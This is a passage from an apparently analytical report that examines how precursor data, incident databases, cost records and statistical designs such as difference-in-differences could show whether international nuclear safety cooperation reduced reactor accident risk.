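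For 2015 to 2024, the formula gives about 2 core damage events per million reactor-years. This is lower than the calculated CDFs of all six plant types that NEI tested, which ranged from 4 to 21 per million. The most dangerous precursors are rare enough to be missing from a single decade, so the lower estimate does not show that the plants are safer than the models indicate. One event with a CCDP of 1 in 100 would have raised the estimate sixfold.

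From the longer American record, Wheatley and colleagues estimate that CDF fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute the fall to new equipment and lessons from the NRC's post-accident action plan. They think the precursors support a recent CDF below 1 in 10,000 for American plants, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000.

Their period averages show a smaller improvement than the hundredfold fall, which presumably compares the worst early years with recent ones. Excluding Three Mile Island, they estimate 2.5 core damage events per 10,000 reactor-years for the whole American record and 0.6 since 1980. From these rates and their reactor-year totals, the average before 1980 works out to about 10 per 10,000, or 17 times the later figure. Including the accident raises the ratio to 36.

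The 17-fold figure is fairer, because Three Mile Island determined where the earlier period ends. Wheatley and colleagues also warn that counting the accident as a certainty overstates the risk, since the relief valve that stuck open might have closed.

Changes in method may account for some of the 17-fold fall. The first precursor study used failure rates averaged over all American light-water reactors, and the NRC cautioned that these did not represent any particular plant. The NRC now has 67 separate plant models, according to Coyne. Still, the fall is much stronger evidence of improvement than the accident count.

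The fall in precursor events is weaker evidence for the international regime. If most of the fall came soon after 1979, it began before most of the regime existed. The American regulator's response to the Three Mile Island accident is a simpler explanation.

### What else can change the count

The number of recorded precursors can change when safety does not. Leeds (2010) explains in *Fiscal Year 2009 Results of the Industry Trends Program* that the number rose suddenly after the NRC began in 2001 to include inspection findings and events with external causes. The agency started its trend analysis in that year to avoid comparing periods in which precursors were counted differently. Under the new definition, precursors showed a statistically significant decline from 2001 to 2008 (p = 0.01).

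Reporting also varies. Operators filed 368 event reports in 2016 and only 137 in 2020, a fall of 63%. Equipment may have become more reliable, or operators may have become less inclined to treat a fault as reportable. They could hardly conceal a storm that cuts off the grid, but most precursors are much less conspicuous. About half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from inspection findings, so the count also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look.

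Closer inspection can make a plant seem more dangerous. Of the 70 precursors in 2011–2020 that were faults rather than disturbances, 16 had existed for at least ten years, and seven of these dated from the plant's construction. Fifteen involved flood protection, which operators and inspectors probably examined more closely after Fukushima. A foreign review team that uncovered an old fault would add a precursor to the count while making the plant safer. An effective international regime could therefore raise the number of precursors at first, and anyone looking only for a decline would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

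Precursor analysis also inherits some of the omissions of PSAs. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models had missed 30% of the notable precursors between 2000 and 2010. Precursor analysis has an advantage over an ordinary PSA here, because a real event can reveal a missing sequence, which the analyst can then add. But the analyst still relies on the model for the remaining steps to core damage, and models often omit fire. Only 23 of the 67 that Coyne describes include it.

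The NRC interprets the trends as evidence that its own oversight works. In the 2020 report, Hunter based this conclusion on the decline in precursors, and in the 2024 report on the absence of any significant increase. One would expect a flat rate if good oversight were holding risk down, but also if oversight made no difference and nothing else changed.

On this reasoning, only a statistically significant increase would count against the NRC, but its test could easily miss a real increase. If the precursor rate had doubled smoothly between 2015 and 2024, a trend test on about 74 events would have detected the increase only about half the time. The 16 precursors involving diesel failures in 2022–2024 equalled the highest three-year total in the programme's history, yet the ten-year trend in these failures was not significant (p = 0.2).

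### Comparing countries

Comparing precursors in countries that took part in the regime to different degrees would help isolate its effect. Wheatley and colleagues made a rough comparison of four regions, shown below. The CDF estimates are per 10,000 reactor-years, with 80% ranges. They exclude the three major accidents and the near miss at Fukushima Daini.

| Region | Reactor-years | Precursors at INES 0–1 | Precursors at INES 3 or above | Estimated CDF |
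|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole record | 4,300 | 245 | 15 | 2.5 (1.4–3.6) |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 245 | 7 | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) |
| Northern and Western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 86 | 7 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 57 | 12 | 1.4 (0.7–2.1) |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 12 | 15 | 4.8 (3.0–6.1) |

Eastern Europe has the highest estimate even without Chernobyl. But only the American figures come from calculations for individual events. For the other regions, Wheatley and colleagues converted INES ratings into conditional core damage probabilities, and they call the results "very imprecise". A single INES level covers a wide range of severity, and the ratings also depend on radiation doses and contamination, which may have little to do with how close a core came to damage.

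The estimates outside the United States depend almost entirely on a few serious events. If events below level 3, Chernobyl and the events at the two Fukushima plants are excluded, and each remaining event is given a CCDP of 0.08, the results are 1.0 for Western Europe and Canada, 1.4 for the Asian group and 4.9 for Eastern Europe, almost the same as the published figures. The published figures therefore depend on about 7, 5 and 14 events respectively.

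The same rule gives a rate of 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years for the United States since 1980, instead of 0.6. The United States then looks worse than Western Europe rather than better, so even the ranking of the two regions depends on the method.

The counts of minor events are not comparable either. Eastern Europe has 12 precursors at levels 0 and 1 but 15 at level 3 or above. Its reactors are unlikely to have had more serious events than minor ones, so many minor ones are probably missing. The Eastern European figure is also a single average over the whole record, and Wheatley and colleagues think it does not reflect later improvements. A series showing when the risk fell would be more useful for judging the regime.

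French and German organisations also calculate CCDPs, but with different methods and aims. To try to make the results comparable, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022) propose two standard models in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, one for pressurised-water reactors and one for boiling-water reactors. Each has fewer than 250 basic events, such as a pump failure or an operator's mistake, while a full plant model has tens of thousands. An analyst can switch safety systems on or off to match a particular plant, and then measure events in different countries with the same "ruler", as Ayoub and colleagues call it.

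This would remove differences caused only by national modelling habits. However, the standard models mostly use American failure rates for equipment. If peer reviews had improved maintenance in one country so that its pumps failed less often, the CCDPs would not reflect that. The improvement could appear only as fewer precursors, and those counts are comparable only if countries report minor faults equally fully. Neither the NRC's series nor the regional estimates meet that condition for countries with different exposure to the regime.

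## Worldwide records of lesser accidents

Regulators outside the United States rarely publish calculated probabilities for individual precursors. Researchers who want a worldwide record therefore compile records of less severe accidents and incidents, such as fires, leaks and long forced shutdowns, and count them or estimate their cost.

Lesser accidents are useful mainly because there are more of them to count. Events that cost at least 20 million dollars happen about 3 times per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 12 times the rate of 2.5 per 10,000 used in the earlier power calculation. Detecting a halving of their rate would take about 6,700 reactor-years, or 16 years with today's fleet instead of 190. But this works only if the records are complete, or at least equally incomplete in every period.

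### Who can see the records

The regime's own records would be the most useful for judging it, but most of them are closed. According to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), the system holds more than 4,300 event reports and receives about 80 new ones a year. A coordinator in each country decides which events are of international interest. Each country also designates the authorised users who submit and pass on reports, according to IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. Reports are "Restricted" by default under OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, and a country can ask for one to be "Confidential".

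The NEA and IAEA explain that restricting access to the reports encourages openness within the nuclear community. An operator may well describe a mistake more frankly if newspapers cannot read the report. But this also prevents outsiders from using the reports to check whether the system works.

Even with full access to the reports, counting them would be misleading. Countries filed 231 in 1985 and 77 in 2018, a fall of two thirds, while the number of reactors grew. The NEA and IAEA warn that a change in the number of reports cannot be associated with a change in safety.

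INES notifications are public for only 12 months, and the European Nuclear Society notes that countries are "encouraged" to share events at level 2 and above, not required to. In mid-November 2026, the IAEA's *Events* listed 24 reports, the oldest from 27 November 2025. Eleven had an INES rating, and only one of those concerned a nuclear power plant, Cofrentes in Spain, where valves that isolate the main steam lines had been out of order for longer than the rules allow. The 13 unrated reports all came from Iran, and nearly all concerned military attacks.

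Laka, a research group in Amsterdam, republishes the older notifications, which go back to 1990. It cautions that the list is incomplete and that national regulators differ in what they report.

Access to other records varies widely. The table combines these access rules with a survey of databases in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018).

| Record | Contents | Access |
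|---|---|---|
| IAEA/NEA incident reporting system | More than 4,300 reports | Authorised users |
| INES notifications | Mainly events at level 2 and above | Public for 12 months |
| WANO database | Several thousand reports a year | Consenting members |
| EU Clearinghouse | About 600 events since 2006 | On request |
| American event reports | Tens of thousands since 1980 | Public, but not searchable by severity |

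### Measuring events by cost

Because too few events had INES ratings, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured events in dollars. According to an earlier version of the study (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), they built their list by searching English-language newspapers, company filings and other published sources for mentions of nuclear power alongside words such as "accident", "leak" and "explosion". They counted any event in the industry, including at mines and fuel factories, that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. The cost of each event includes damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death.

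Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014, of which only 72 had an INES rating. For their main analysis, they kept the roughly 100 events that cost at least 20 million dollars, because people often fail to report or even notice smaller ones.

The rate of these events dropped sharply around the time of Chernobyl. Wheatley and colleagues fitted one trend from 1970 to the accident and another from the accident to 2014. Their coefficients imply a rate of 9.8 per 1,000 reactor-years just before Chernobyl and 4.1 just after, a fall by a factor of 2.4. The rate had no statistically significant trend within either period (p = 0.46 and 0.45).

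Two separate trends fit the data better than a single steady decline of about 5% a year, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. But the penalty does not correct for the fact that the break around 1986 was suggested by the same data. Regression to the mean is a smaller problem here than with core melts, because Chernobyl is only one of dozens of events.

Cost is an imperfect measure of danger. In 2007, an earthquake shut down all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate that the event cost at least 12.6 billion dollars, yet it was rated 0 on the INES severity scale. A 1982 accident at Chernobyl's Unit 1 was rated 5 but cost at most 100 million dollars. Wheatley and colleagues also found minor incidents that cost around a billion dollars, partly because regulatory pressure led to long shutdowns. Stricter regulation can therefore increase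 the number of expensive events while making plants safer.

### Fewer events, same extreme risk

The cost of nuclear events has an extremely heavy tail, which means that very large losses are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. For events since 1980, Wheatley and colleagues found that the chance of an event costing more than c million dollars, given that it costs at least 20 million, is approximately

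(20/c)^0.55

By this formula, 12% of such events cost more than a billion dollars and 0.7% cost as much as Fukushima, estimated at 166 billion dollars. In the published version, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

As with American precursors, the number of events can therefore fall a lot while the expected loss hardly changes. If an industry had 98 moderate events costing $100 million each and two disasters costing $200 billion each, preventing half of the moderate events would cut the count by 49% but the total cost by only about 1%.

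This could easily happen in practice, because different measures prevent different events. Better maintenance makes a pump or generator less likely to fail by itself, but it does little against a tsunami that floods every generator at once.

Wheatley and colleagues think the distribution of costs changed soon after Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards, while the distribution's tail became heavier. A test of whether the two sets of costs came from the same distribution gave a p-value of 0.015. They note that better safety controls in complex systems often prevent small events but lead to more or larger extreme ones, and ask whether this happened here.

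The evidence that extreme events became more likely is weak. The three most expensive events all happened after 1980, but so did 59 of the 103 events above the threshold. If cost had nothing to do with date, there would still be an 18% chance that the three largest all fell after 1980. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting of small events after Three Mile Island could also partly explain the lower median.

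They also argue that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the rest. Their best evidence is that four accidents cluster between 7 and 8 on a logarithmic scale of radiation release, far above all the others (p = 0.04). Three Mile Island is one of the four, at 7.9, and Chernobyl is at 8.0. These values imply that Chernobyl released only about a quarter more radioactivity than Three Mile Island, which is hard to believe because the containment at Three Mile Island held nearly all of the radioactivity from that accident.

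The weaker claim, that a few disasters dominate the losses, does not depend on dragon kings, and it holds even with large errors in the cost estimates. The 2015 version put the cost of Chernobyl at 32 billion dollars, while Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues later put it at 213 to 356 billion.

### Did operators learn from experience?

Rose and Sweeting, whose core-melt estimate used only four accidents, turned to lesser events to test whether operators learn. They measured experience by N, the total number of reactor-years that the world had accumulated. In the simplest version of their model, the expected number of events per reactor-year is

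e(N) = α · exp(−βN)

where α is the rate at the start and β is the speed of learning. If β is zero, the rate never changes. The number of events in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is e(N) times the number of reactors operating.

The Guardian's list, which had 16 events at INES level 2 or above, gave no clear evidence of learning. The estimated rate fell from 1.2 to 0.9 events per 1,000 reactor-years, but the fall was far from statistically significant (p = 0.78). When the first event, in 1957, was left out, the estimated rate rose instead, though this was not significant either.

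Sovacool's list, with 94 events after exclusions, gave a different result. The rate fell from 0.010 events per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010 (p = 0.029). For this list, Rose and Sweeting added a second exponential term to allow for faster learning in the early years, but the difference between early and late learning was not significant. Their 95% range for β corresponds to a fall of 13% to 79% between 1963 and 2010. They call the improvement small because experience grew more than 150-fold over that period.

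The two lists disagree partly because the Guardian's depends on INES ratings and Sovacool's on deaths or property damage above $50,000. But the main reason is probably that the Guardian's list has only 16 events. The estimate of β from those events is so uncertain that it is compatible with the value from Sovacool's list. If the true rate had fallen as Sovacool's list suggests, a test on the Guardian's list would have detected the fall only about 16% of the time.

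Both lists also have large gaps. The Guardian's list has no rated events for 19 years after 1957, although Rose and Sweeting themselves count the 1967 accident at Chapelcross as a core melt. Events at level 2 or above appear only about four times as common as core melts, and events on Sovacool's list about 15 times as common. American operators alone sent the NRC more than 6,600 event reports between 1990 and 1992.

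The label "learning" is also too narrow for β. Experience only increases, so anything that lowered the recorded rate over time would produce a positive value, including better designs and less complete reporting. If the true rate had stayed at 0.010 while the share of events that reached the list fell from 100% to 40%, the recorded rate would have fallen to 0.004 without any learning.

### Fifty-four American events

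Rose and Sweeting tested whether countries reported events evenly by comparing each country's events with its reactor-years. Outside the United States, events rose roughly in proportion to reactor-years, at about 3.7 per 1,000. At that rate, the United States should have had about 15 events, but Sovacool's list contains 54.

Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Either American reactors had events at nearly four times the rate of others, or American events were much more likely to reach the list. Rose and Sweeting say their data cannot show which is true. If every country really had the American rate, the list would be missing about 120 events from outside the United States, three times the 40 it includes.

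Reporting seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap. The United States has an open regulator and an English-language press, and Wheatley and colleagues relied on English sources when they extended Sovacool's list. India also has a high count, with seven events in 357 reactor-years, compared with the 1.3 expected at the average rate for countries other than the United States. Russia has two in 947 reactor-years. Few engineers would take the roughly ninefold difference between the Indian and Russian rates as a measure of relative safety.

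Uneven reporting can also create a false trend. If reactors close in countries that publish their incidents and open in countries that publish fewer of them, the recorded world rate will fall even if reactors are no safer.

### The ETH Zurich database

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a larger database to overcome some of these problems. They consulted more than a thousand documents and found official sources for over 90% of about 900 events. An expert in nuclear technology reviewed the entries, and the group assigned INES ratings where none existed. They think the database is reasonably complete for events rated level 2 or higher, but not for lower-rated ones.

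Data from official sources still show an excess of North American events. The region has 55% of the events that might have affected the core but only 29% of the world's reactor-years, so its recorded rate is three times that of all other regions combined. The database also contains few incidents from before 1990, when INES was introduced, so comparing all incidents before and after Chernobyl would be biased towards showing an increase.

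The database is better for studying how events begin. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes a later version with 1,250 events, 52% of which started outside the nuclear island, the part of the plant that contains the reactor and its main systems. Human and organisational factors contributed about as much as technical ones.

*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) uses this database and standard plant models to attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, meaning causes external to the system. In the 2018 version of the database, only 13% of events had an external trigger, such as a natural hazard or a loss of grid power. If those events carried 95% of the risk, they would be, on average, about 130 times as dangerous as the other events. If external causes included everything outside the nuclear island, the factor would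 still be about 18.

The two studies may define external causes differently, so these factors are only rough, but they suggest that a count of all events would mostly track the less dangerous kind. A peer review that reduced operators' mistakes could lower the count substantially and the risk only slightly, while a standard that led to higher flood walls could do the opposite.

Sornette and Ayoub calculate that new designs focused on external causes could cut Fukushima-scale accidents to about one per 300 years of worldwide operation. Their projection is for future reactors, so it does not measure past improvement.

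### Explaining the fall after 1986

If the rate of expensive events did fall by more than half around 1986, better technology and practices were the likely cause, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) suggest in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*. The international regime could have contributed to both, but the timing gives little evidence that it did. The two treaties of 1986 dealt mainly with the aftermath of accidents, and WANO and the Convention on Nuclear Safety came years later.

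If those later institutions had greatly reduced the number of expensive events, we would expect the rate to have kept falling after 1986. The fitted trend is a decline of 1.5% a year, with a 95% range from a 5% decline to a 2% increase. Over 28 years, that range runs from a fall of more than three quarters to a doubling. The data therefore do not rule out a substantial benefit, but they provide no real evidence of one.

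National reforms are at least as good an explanation for the fall as international cooperation. North America had 31 of the 61 expensive events between 1980 and 2014, so the world trend depends heavily on what happened there. The reforms that American operators and the NRC made after Three Mile Island could explain much of the fall. Cooperation among operators within one country could easily have the same effect as cooperation between countries.

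The fleet also aged, because the number of reactors grew quickly until about 1990 and then levelled off. If a reactor has three times as many events a year in its first five years as it does later, and the share of such young reactors falls from 40% to 10%, the average rate falls by a third without any reform. The rate may later rise again, since NEA and IAEA report that ageing can affect every component installed at construction. Closing the worst plants also lowers the average, even if no surviving plant improves. Whether that counts as a benefit of the regime depends on why the plants closed.

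The incident reports contain some direct evidence about whether countries learn from one another. NEA and IAEA found that events similar to those of earlier years recurred in 2015–2017, apparently because plants had not always applied the earlier lessons. In IAEA's *Report on Safety Lessons Learned from Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences Worldwide*, a safety officer says OSART missions have found that insufficient use of such experience was a root cause of several significant events. These are failures of the reporting system, or of the people who should have acted on it. Its successes are much harder to count, because no database records the accidents that foreign reports helped to prevent.

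## Comparisons that could separate the regime from other causes

Nobody can list the accidents that the regime prevented, but the risk at plants less exposed to it could stand in for λ₀, the risk in a world without the regime. This comparison works only if the groups of plants are otherwise alike, and many other things made reactors safer over the same decades.

### Rival explanations

Several possible causes usually act on the same plants at once. EDF, the company that runs all of France's power reactors, has cut its average number of automatic shutdowns by a factor of four in twenty years, according to its *Universal Registration Document 2022*. The company credits its own efforts, but its plants also host WANO reviews, are overseen by a national regulator and lose revenue whenever a reactor stops.

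National regulation is probably the strongest alternative to the international regime as an explanation for safety differences. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had lower rates of reportable safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices, and that doubling an inspector's experience raised the staff's emergency training scores by only 0.3 percentage points. All these plants are in one country under one treaty, so the treaty can hardly explain the differences between them.

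Commercial interest can also make a power station more reliable. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites research finding that forced outages fell by 25% in Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. No nuclear reviewers visited those plants, so large gains in reliability are possible without such reviews.

Engineers learn from running the same equipment for decades. In *Are older nuclear reactors less safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) found that each additional year of age raised the expected number of automatic shutdowns at France's 900-megawatt reactors by 15% in 1997, but by only 6% in 2014. EDF may have learned to manage ageing parts, though some of that knowledge could have come from abroad.

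Closing even a few weak plants can lower the average risk a lot. If eight reactors have a CDF of 2 per 100,000 reactor-years and two have a CDF of 20, the average is 5.6. Closing the two worst lowers it to 2.0, a drop of nearly two thirds. Researchers can remove this effect by tracking only the reactors that stay open throughout the study, but they then miss any closures that the regime brought about.

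Chance is a bigger problem for single plants than for the world, because even a weak plant has few precursors. If a plant invites reviewers after an unusually bad year, the following year will probably be better because of regression to the mean.

The regime could work through some of these rival causes. If a government gives its regulator more inspectors because of an IAEA review, and the inspectors make plants safer, the regime deserves some of the credit. A researcher who held the number of inspectors constant would leave that benefit out of the estimate of the regime's effect. A safer approach is to adjust only for things settled before the review, such as a reactor's design and age.

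### Compliance and effect

Political scientists face the same problem with treaties on arms, trade and pollution. By the 1990s, the "managerial" school had found that states mostly comply with their treaties despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to make. They imagine a school board member who cuts the budget for orchestra rehearsals, hears few mistakes at concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

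Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their example is two countries that each impose a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain from lower tariffs, but each is tempted to cheat, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the agreed cut gets deeper. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If states are unwilling to punish one another, they will tend to sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

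One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and they cite two analyses suggesting that the treaty added little to what polluters would have done voluntarily.

The IAEA's best-known figure for the success of its plant reviews is open to the same objection. World Nuclear News reports that by the follow-up visit, usually 18 months after an OSART mission, plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95% of the issues the mission raised. The host and the IAEA agree beforehand which areas the team will assess. Suppose a plant completes 95 of 100 recommendations. Its completion rate is 95% whether the mission caused 15 of those changes, because the plant would have made the other 80 anyway, or 75 of them, because it would have made only 20.

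Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if states rarely gain from cheating in the areas that treaties regulate. They also accept that some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions, including the START treaty, which cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40%. However, the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues expect the managerial school to reply that trade and the environment work differently from arms control.

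That reply is partly persuasive for nuclear safety. An operator who learns from a foreign report that a valve tends to stick has good reason to replace it, even without a threat of punishment. A shallow obligation to share information could therefore prevent accidents. But the incentive is incomplete because fallout crosses borders and the law limits what owners must pay for a catastrophe. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no sanctions, so under Downs and colleagues' theory it should improve safety less where safety measures are expensive and mostly benefit other people.

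### A scale between no regime and the best possible one

Helm and Sprinz (1999) measure a regime against what would have happened without it and against the best that states could have achieved together. Their score is

E = (AP − NR)/(CO − NR)

where AP is actual performance, NR is the no-regime counterfactual and CO is the collective optimum. It is 0 if the regime changed nothing and 1 if it achieved everything possible.

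They applied the score to European treaties on acid rain. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 49% between 1980 and 1993, but the experts they consulted thought emissions would have fallen by 41% without the regime. By that estimate, the regime accounts for 8 of the 49 percentage points. The collective optimum was a 62% cut, and the regime's score was 0.39. For nitrogen oxides, where they had estimates from only one expert, the score was 0.31.

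Helm and Sprinz calculate the optimum from the same estimates. They assume that, without a regime, each country cuts pollution until the last cut costs as much as the damage it prevents at home. At the optimum, each country also counts the damage prevented abroad. The same reasoning applies to reactors, because a government acting alone has little reason to pay to protect its neighbours from fallout.

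The score depends heavily on the estimate of what would have happened without the regime. If the experts had put that estimate at 46% instead of 41%, with the same optimum, the score would have fallen from 0.39 to about 0.19. The uncertainty would be far worse for core damage. Suppose the actual core damage frequency is 5 per 100,000 reactor-years and the best achievable is 1. The score is 0.56 if the frequency without the regime would have been 10, 0.2 if it would have been 6, and zero if it would have been 5. Nobody knows that frequency well enough to choose between these.

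In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) answer several objections to the method from Oran Young, a leading scholar of international regimes. They agree with him that states acting alone could settle into more than one stable outcome, so there may be no single counterfactual. Young also argued that assuming no cooperation without a regime exaggerates the regime's effect. They reply that states acting independently may still cooperate to some extent, because governments need not care only about material gain. In one kind of experiment, people gave 40% to 60% of their money to a common pool, although purely selfish players would have given nothing.

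Young further objected that the score leaves out broader economic and technological forces. Hovi and colleagues answer that every theory in political science leaves something out, which is true but of little help in estimating λ₀. Young also doubts that analysts can agree on the optimum. They may not need to agree on it to judge whether the nuclear regime made a difference, because calculating the regime effect, λ₀ − λ₁, requires the counterfactual but not the optimum.

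In a later rejoinder, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), Hovi and colleagues call the method imperfect and say that Young seems to think it fundamentally flawed. Young and Underdal nevertheless agree that regimes make a difference. With Helmut Breitmeier, they reached that conclusion by comparing the results of two large research projects on environmental treaties (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*). This is some reason to expect that the nuclear regime also had an effect, but it doesn't show how large that effect was.

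### Plants reviewed at different times

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how IAEA reviews, WANO reviews or the Convention on Nuclear Safety affect safety at individual plants. Plants host reviews at different times, so a researcher could make such an estimate by comparing plants that have just had an OSART mission with plants still waiting for one.

This would require the date of every mission and a count of precursors or similar events at each plant, beginning well before its first mission. The IAEA keeps a database, going back to 1991, of OSART results that hosts have agreed to release. It shares them on request with organisations and individuals in the nuclear industry (IAEA, *What happens after an OSART mission?*). Comparable event counts are harder to get outside the United States.

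The researcher would also have to assume that the date of a mission was unrelated to other changes in the plant's safety. This is probably false, because missions come by invitation, and states asked for them more often after Fukushima, when they were also reassessing their plants against earthquakes and floods. The researcher would then attribute some of the benefit of new flood defences to the missions. Other errors would understate the missions' effect. Staff may fix faults while preparing for a visit, so part of the improvement comes before the official date. An owner may also apply the lessons at its other plants, which makes the comparison group safer.

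WANO reviews avoid part of this problem because they follow a regular cycle, so their timing depends less on how a plant is doing. Since Fukushima, WANO has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. But with every member on the same cycle, there are hardly any unreviewed plants for comparison.

Comparing plants at different points in the review cycle would miss any lasting benefit. Suppose a plant would have 10 precursors per 100 reactor-years without reviews. With reviews, the rate is 7.0 just after each visit and rises to 7.4 just before the next. The reviews have cut the rate by about 28% on average, but comparing newly reviewed plants with plants about to be reviewed would show an effect of only 5%.

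EDF carries out its own evaluation of each French plant jointly with the WANO review, using some 40 inspectors over three weeks. A study of the review dates could therefore measure the combined effect of the two, but not the effect of the WANO review alone.

Treaty dates are even less useful, because nearly all countries with reactors have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and a government that ratified early may also have been quicker to strengthen its regulator.

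### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in one group with the change in another. Write A₁ and A₂ for the event rate before and after at plants that joined a programme, and B₁ and B₂ for the rates at plants that did not. The estimated effect is

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Subtracting B's change removes anything that raised or lowered both rates by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, but one has to assume that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The comparison requires event counts for both groups in both periods, collected under the same rules.

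The best-known nuclear example comes from a change of ownership in the United States. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram 2012) reports that almost half of the country's 103 reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, beginning in the late 1990s. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed with the utilities, before and after the sales. The median sale was in 2001.

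Hausman looked at fires, workers' radiation doses, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, so Hausman concludes only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Over the same period, the sold reactors increased their output by about 10 percentage points, which one might expect to expose them to more unsafe events.

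The design is credible because the NRC regulated both groups. A new federal rule or a better pump available to everyone would have helped both sold and unsold reactors. Hausman also adjusted for differences in technology and size. Hausman thinks the sold reactors probably improved because an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money when a reactor stops, whereas a utility can often pass its costs on to customers. This supports the idea that commercial interest can improve safety, though Hausman says this depends on a strong regulator able to shut dangerous plants. The incentive may also fail at a plant about to close, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

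But the sales changed more than the owners' incentives. The industry consolidated at the same time, until three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity, so some of the improvement may have come from managers having more reactors to learn from. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later reanalysed the data on reactor shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. The claim that the sales improved safety therefore looks fragile, though it is easier to defend the view that they did no obvious harm.

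Even with about 50 reactors in each group, a shared regulator and good public records, whether the result is significant can depend on two years of data. A study of the international regime would have a much weaker comparison group. The most likely problem is that all the plants in a country join a programme at the same time, while their government is also changing other things.

### A worked example with precursor rates

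In a hypothetical example, all the reactors in country A start hosting peer reviews in the same year, while none in country B do. Before the reviews, A records 12 precursors per 100 reactor-years and B records 8. The table shows what a difference-in-differences study would find in five situations.

| What really happened | A, before and after | B, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
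| Reviews cut A's rate by a quarter | 12 and 9 | 8 and 8 | −3 |
| Reviews did nothing, but A's regulator ordered new equipment that cut the rate by a quarter | 12 and 9 | 8 and 8 | −3 |
| Reviews did nothing, but A stopped requiring reports of a quarter of its precursors | 12 and 9 | 8 and 8 | −3 |
| Reviews did nothing, but both countries made a reform that cut their rates by a quarter | 12 and 9 | 8 and 6 | −1 |
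| Reviews cut A's true rate from 16 to 12, and A went from reporting 75% of precursors to reporting all of them | 12 and 12 | 8 and 8 | 0 |

A national reform in country A produces the same figures as an effective review programme, because every reactor in A gets the reform and the reviews together. A looser reporting rule also produces the same figures, even though A's reactors are no safer. A researcher cannot distinguish these three cases with better statistics and would have to know what else changed in A that year.

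A reform that cuts both countries' rates by a quarter creates a false effect of −1 under subtraction, because a quarter of 12 is 3 and a quarter of 8 is 2. Comparing ratios gives the correct estimate of zero, because both rates fell to 75% of their earlier level. But if the reform had removed the same number of precursors from each country, only subtraction would give the correct estimate.

In the last case, the reviews work but appear useless because staff have also learned to report more. This could realistically happen, since peer reviewers encourage openness about mistakes.

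Difference-in-differences also needs a lot of data, because all four rates contain random error. With 40 reactors in each country and five years of data on each side of the reviews, A would record on average 24 precursors before the reviews and 18 after, and B would record about 16 in each period. A two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a rise as well as a fall, would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the real one-quarter fall in A's rate. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 80 years of data on each side, or about 19 if the reviews halved A's rate.

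Researchers can check whether the two countries' rates moved together for several years before the reviews began. If they did not, the comparison is suspect. Similar earlier trends make the parallel trends assumption more plausible, but this check would not detect a reform introduced in the same year as the reviews.

### Dose-response

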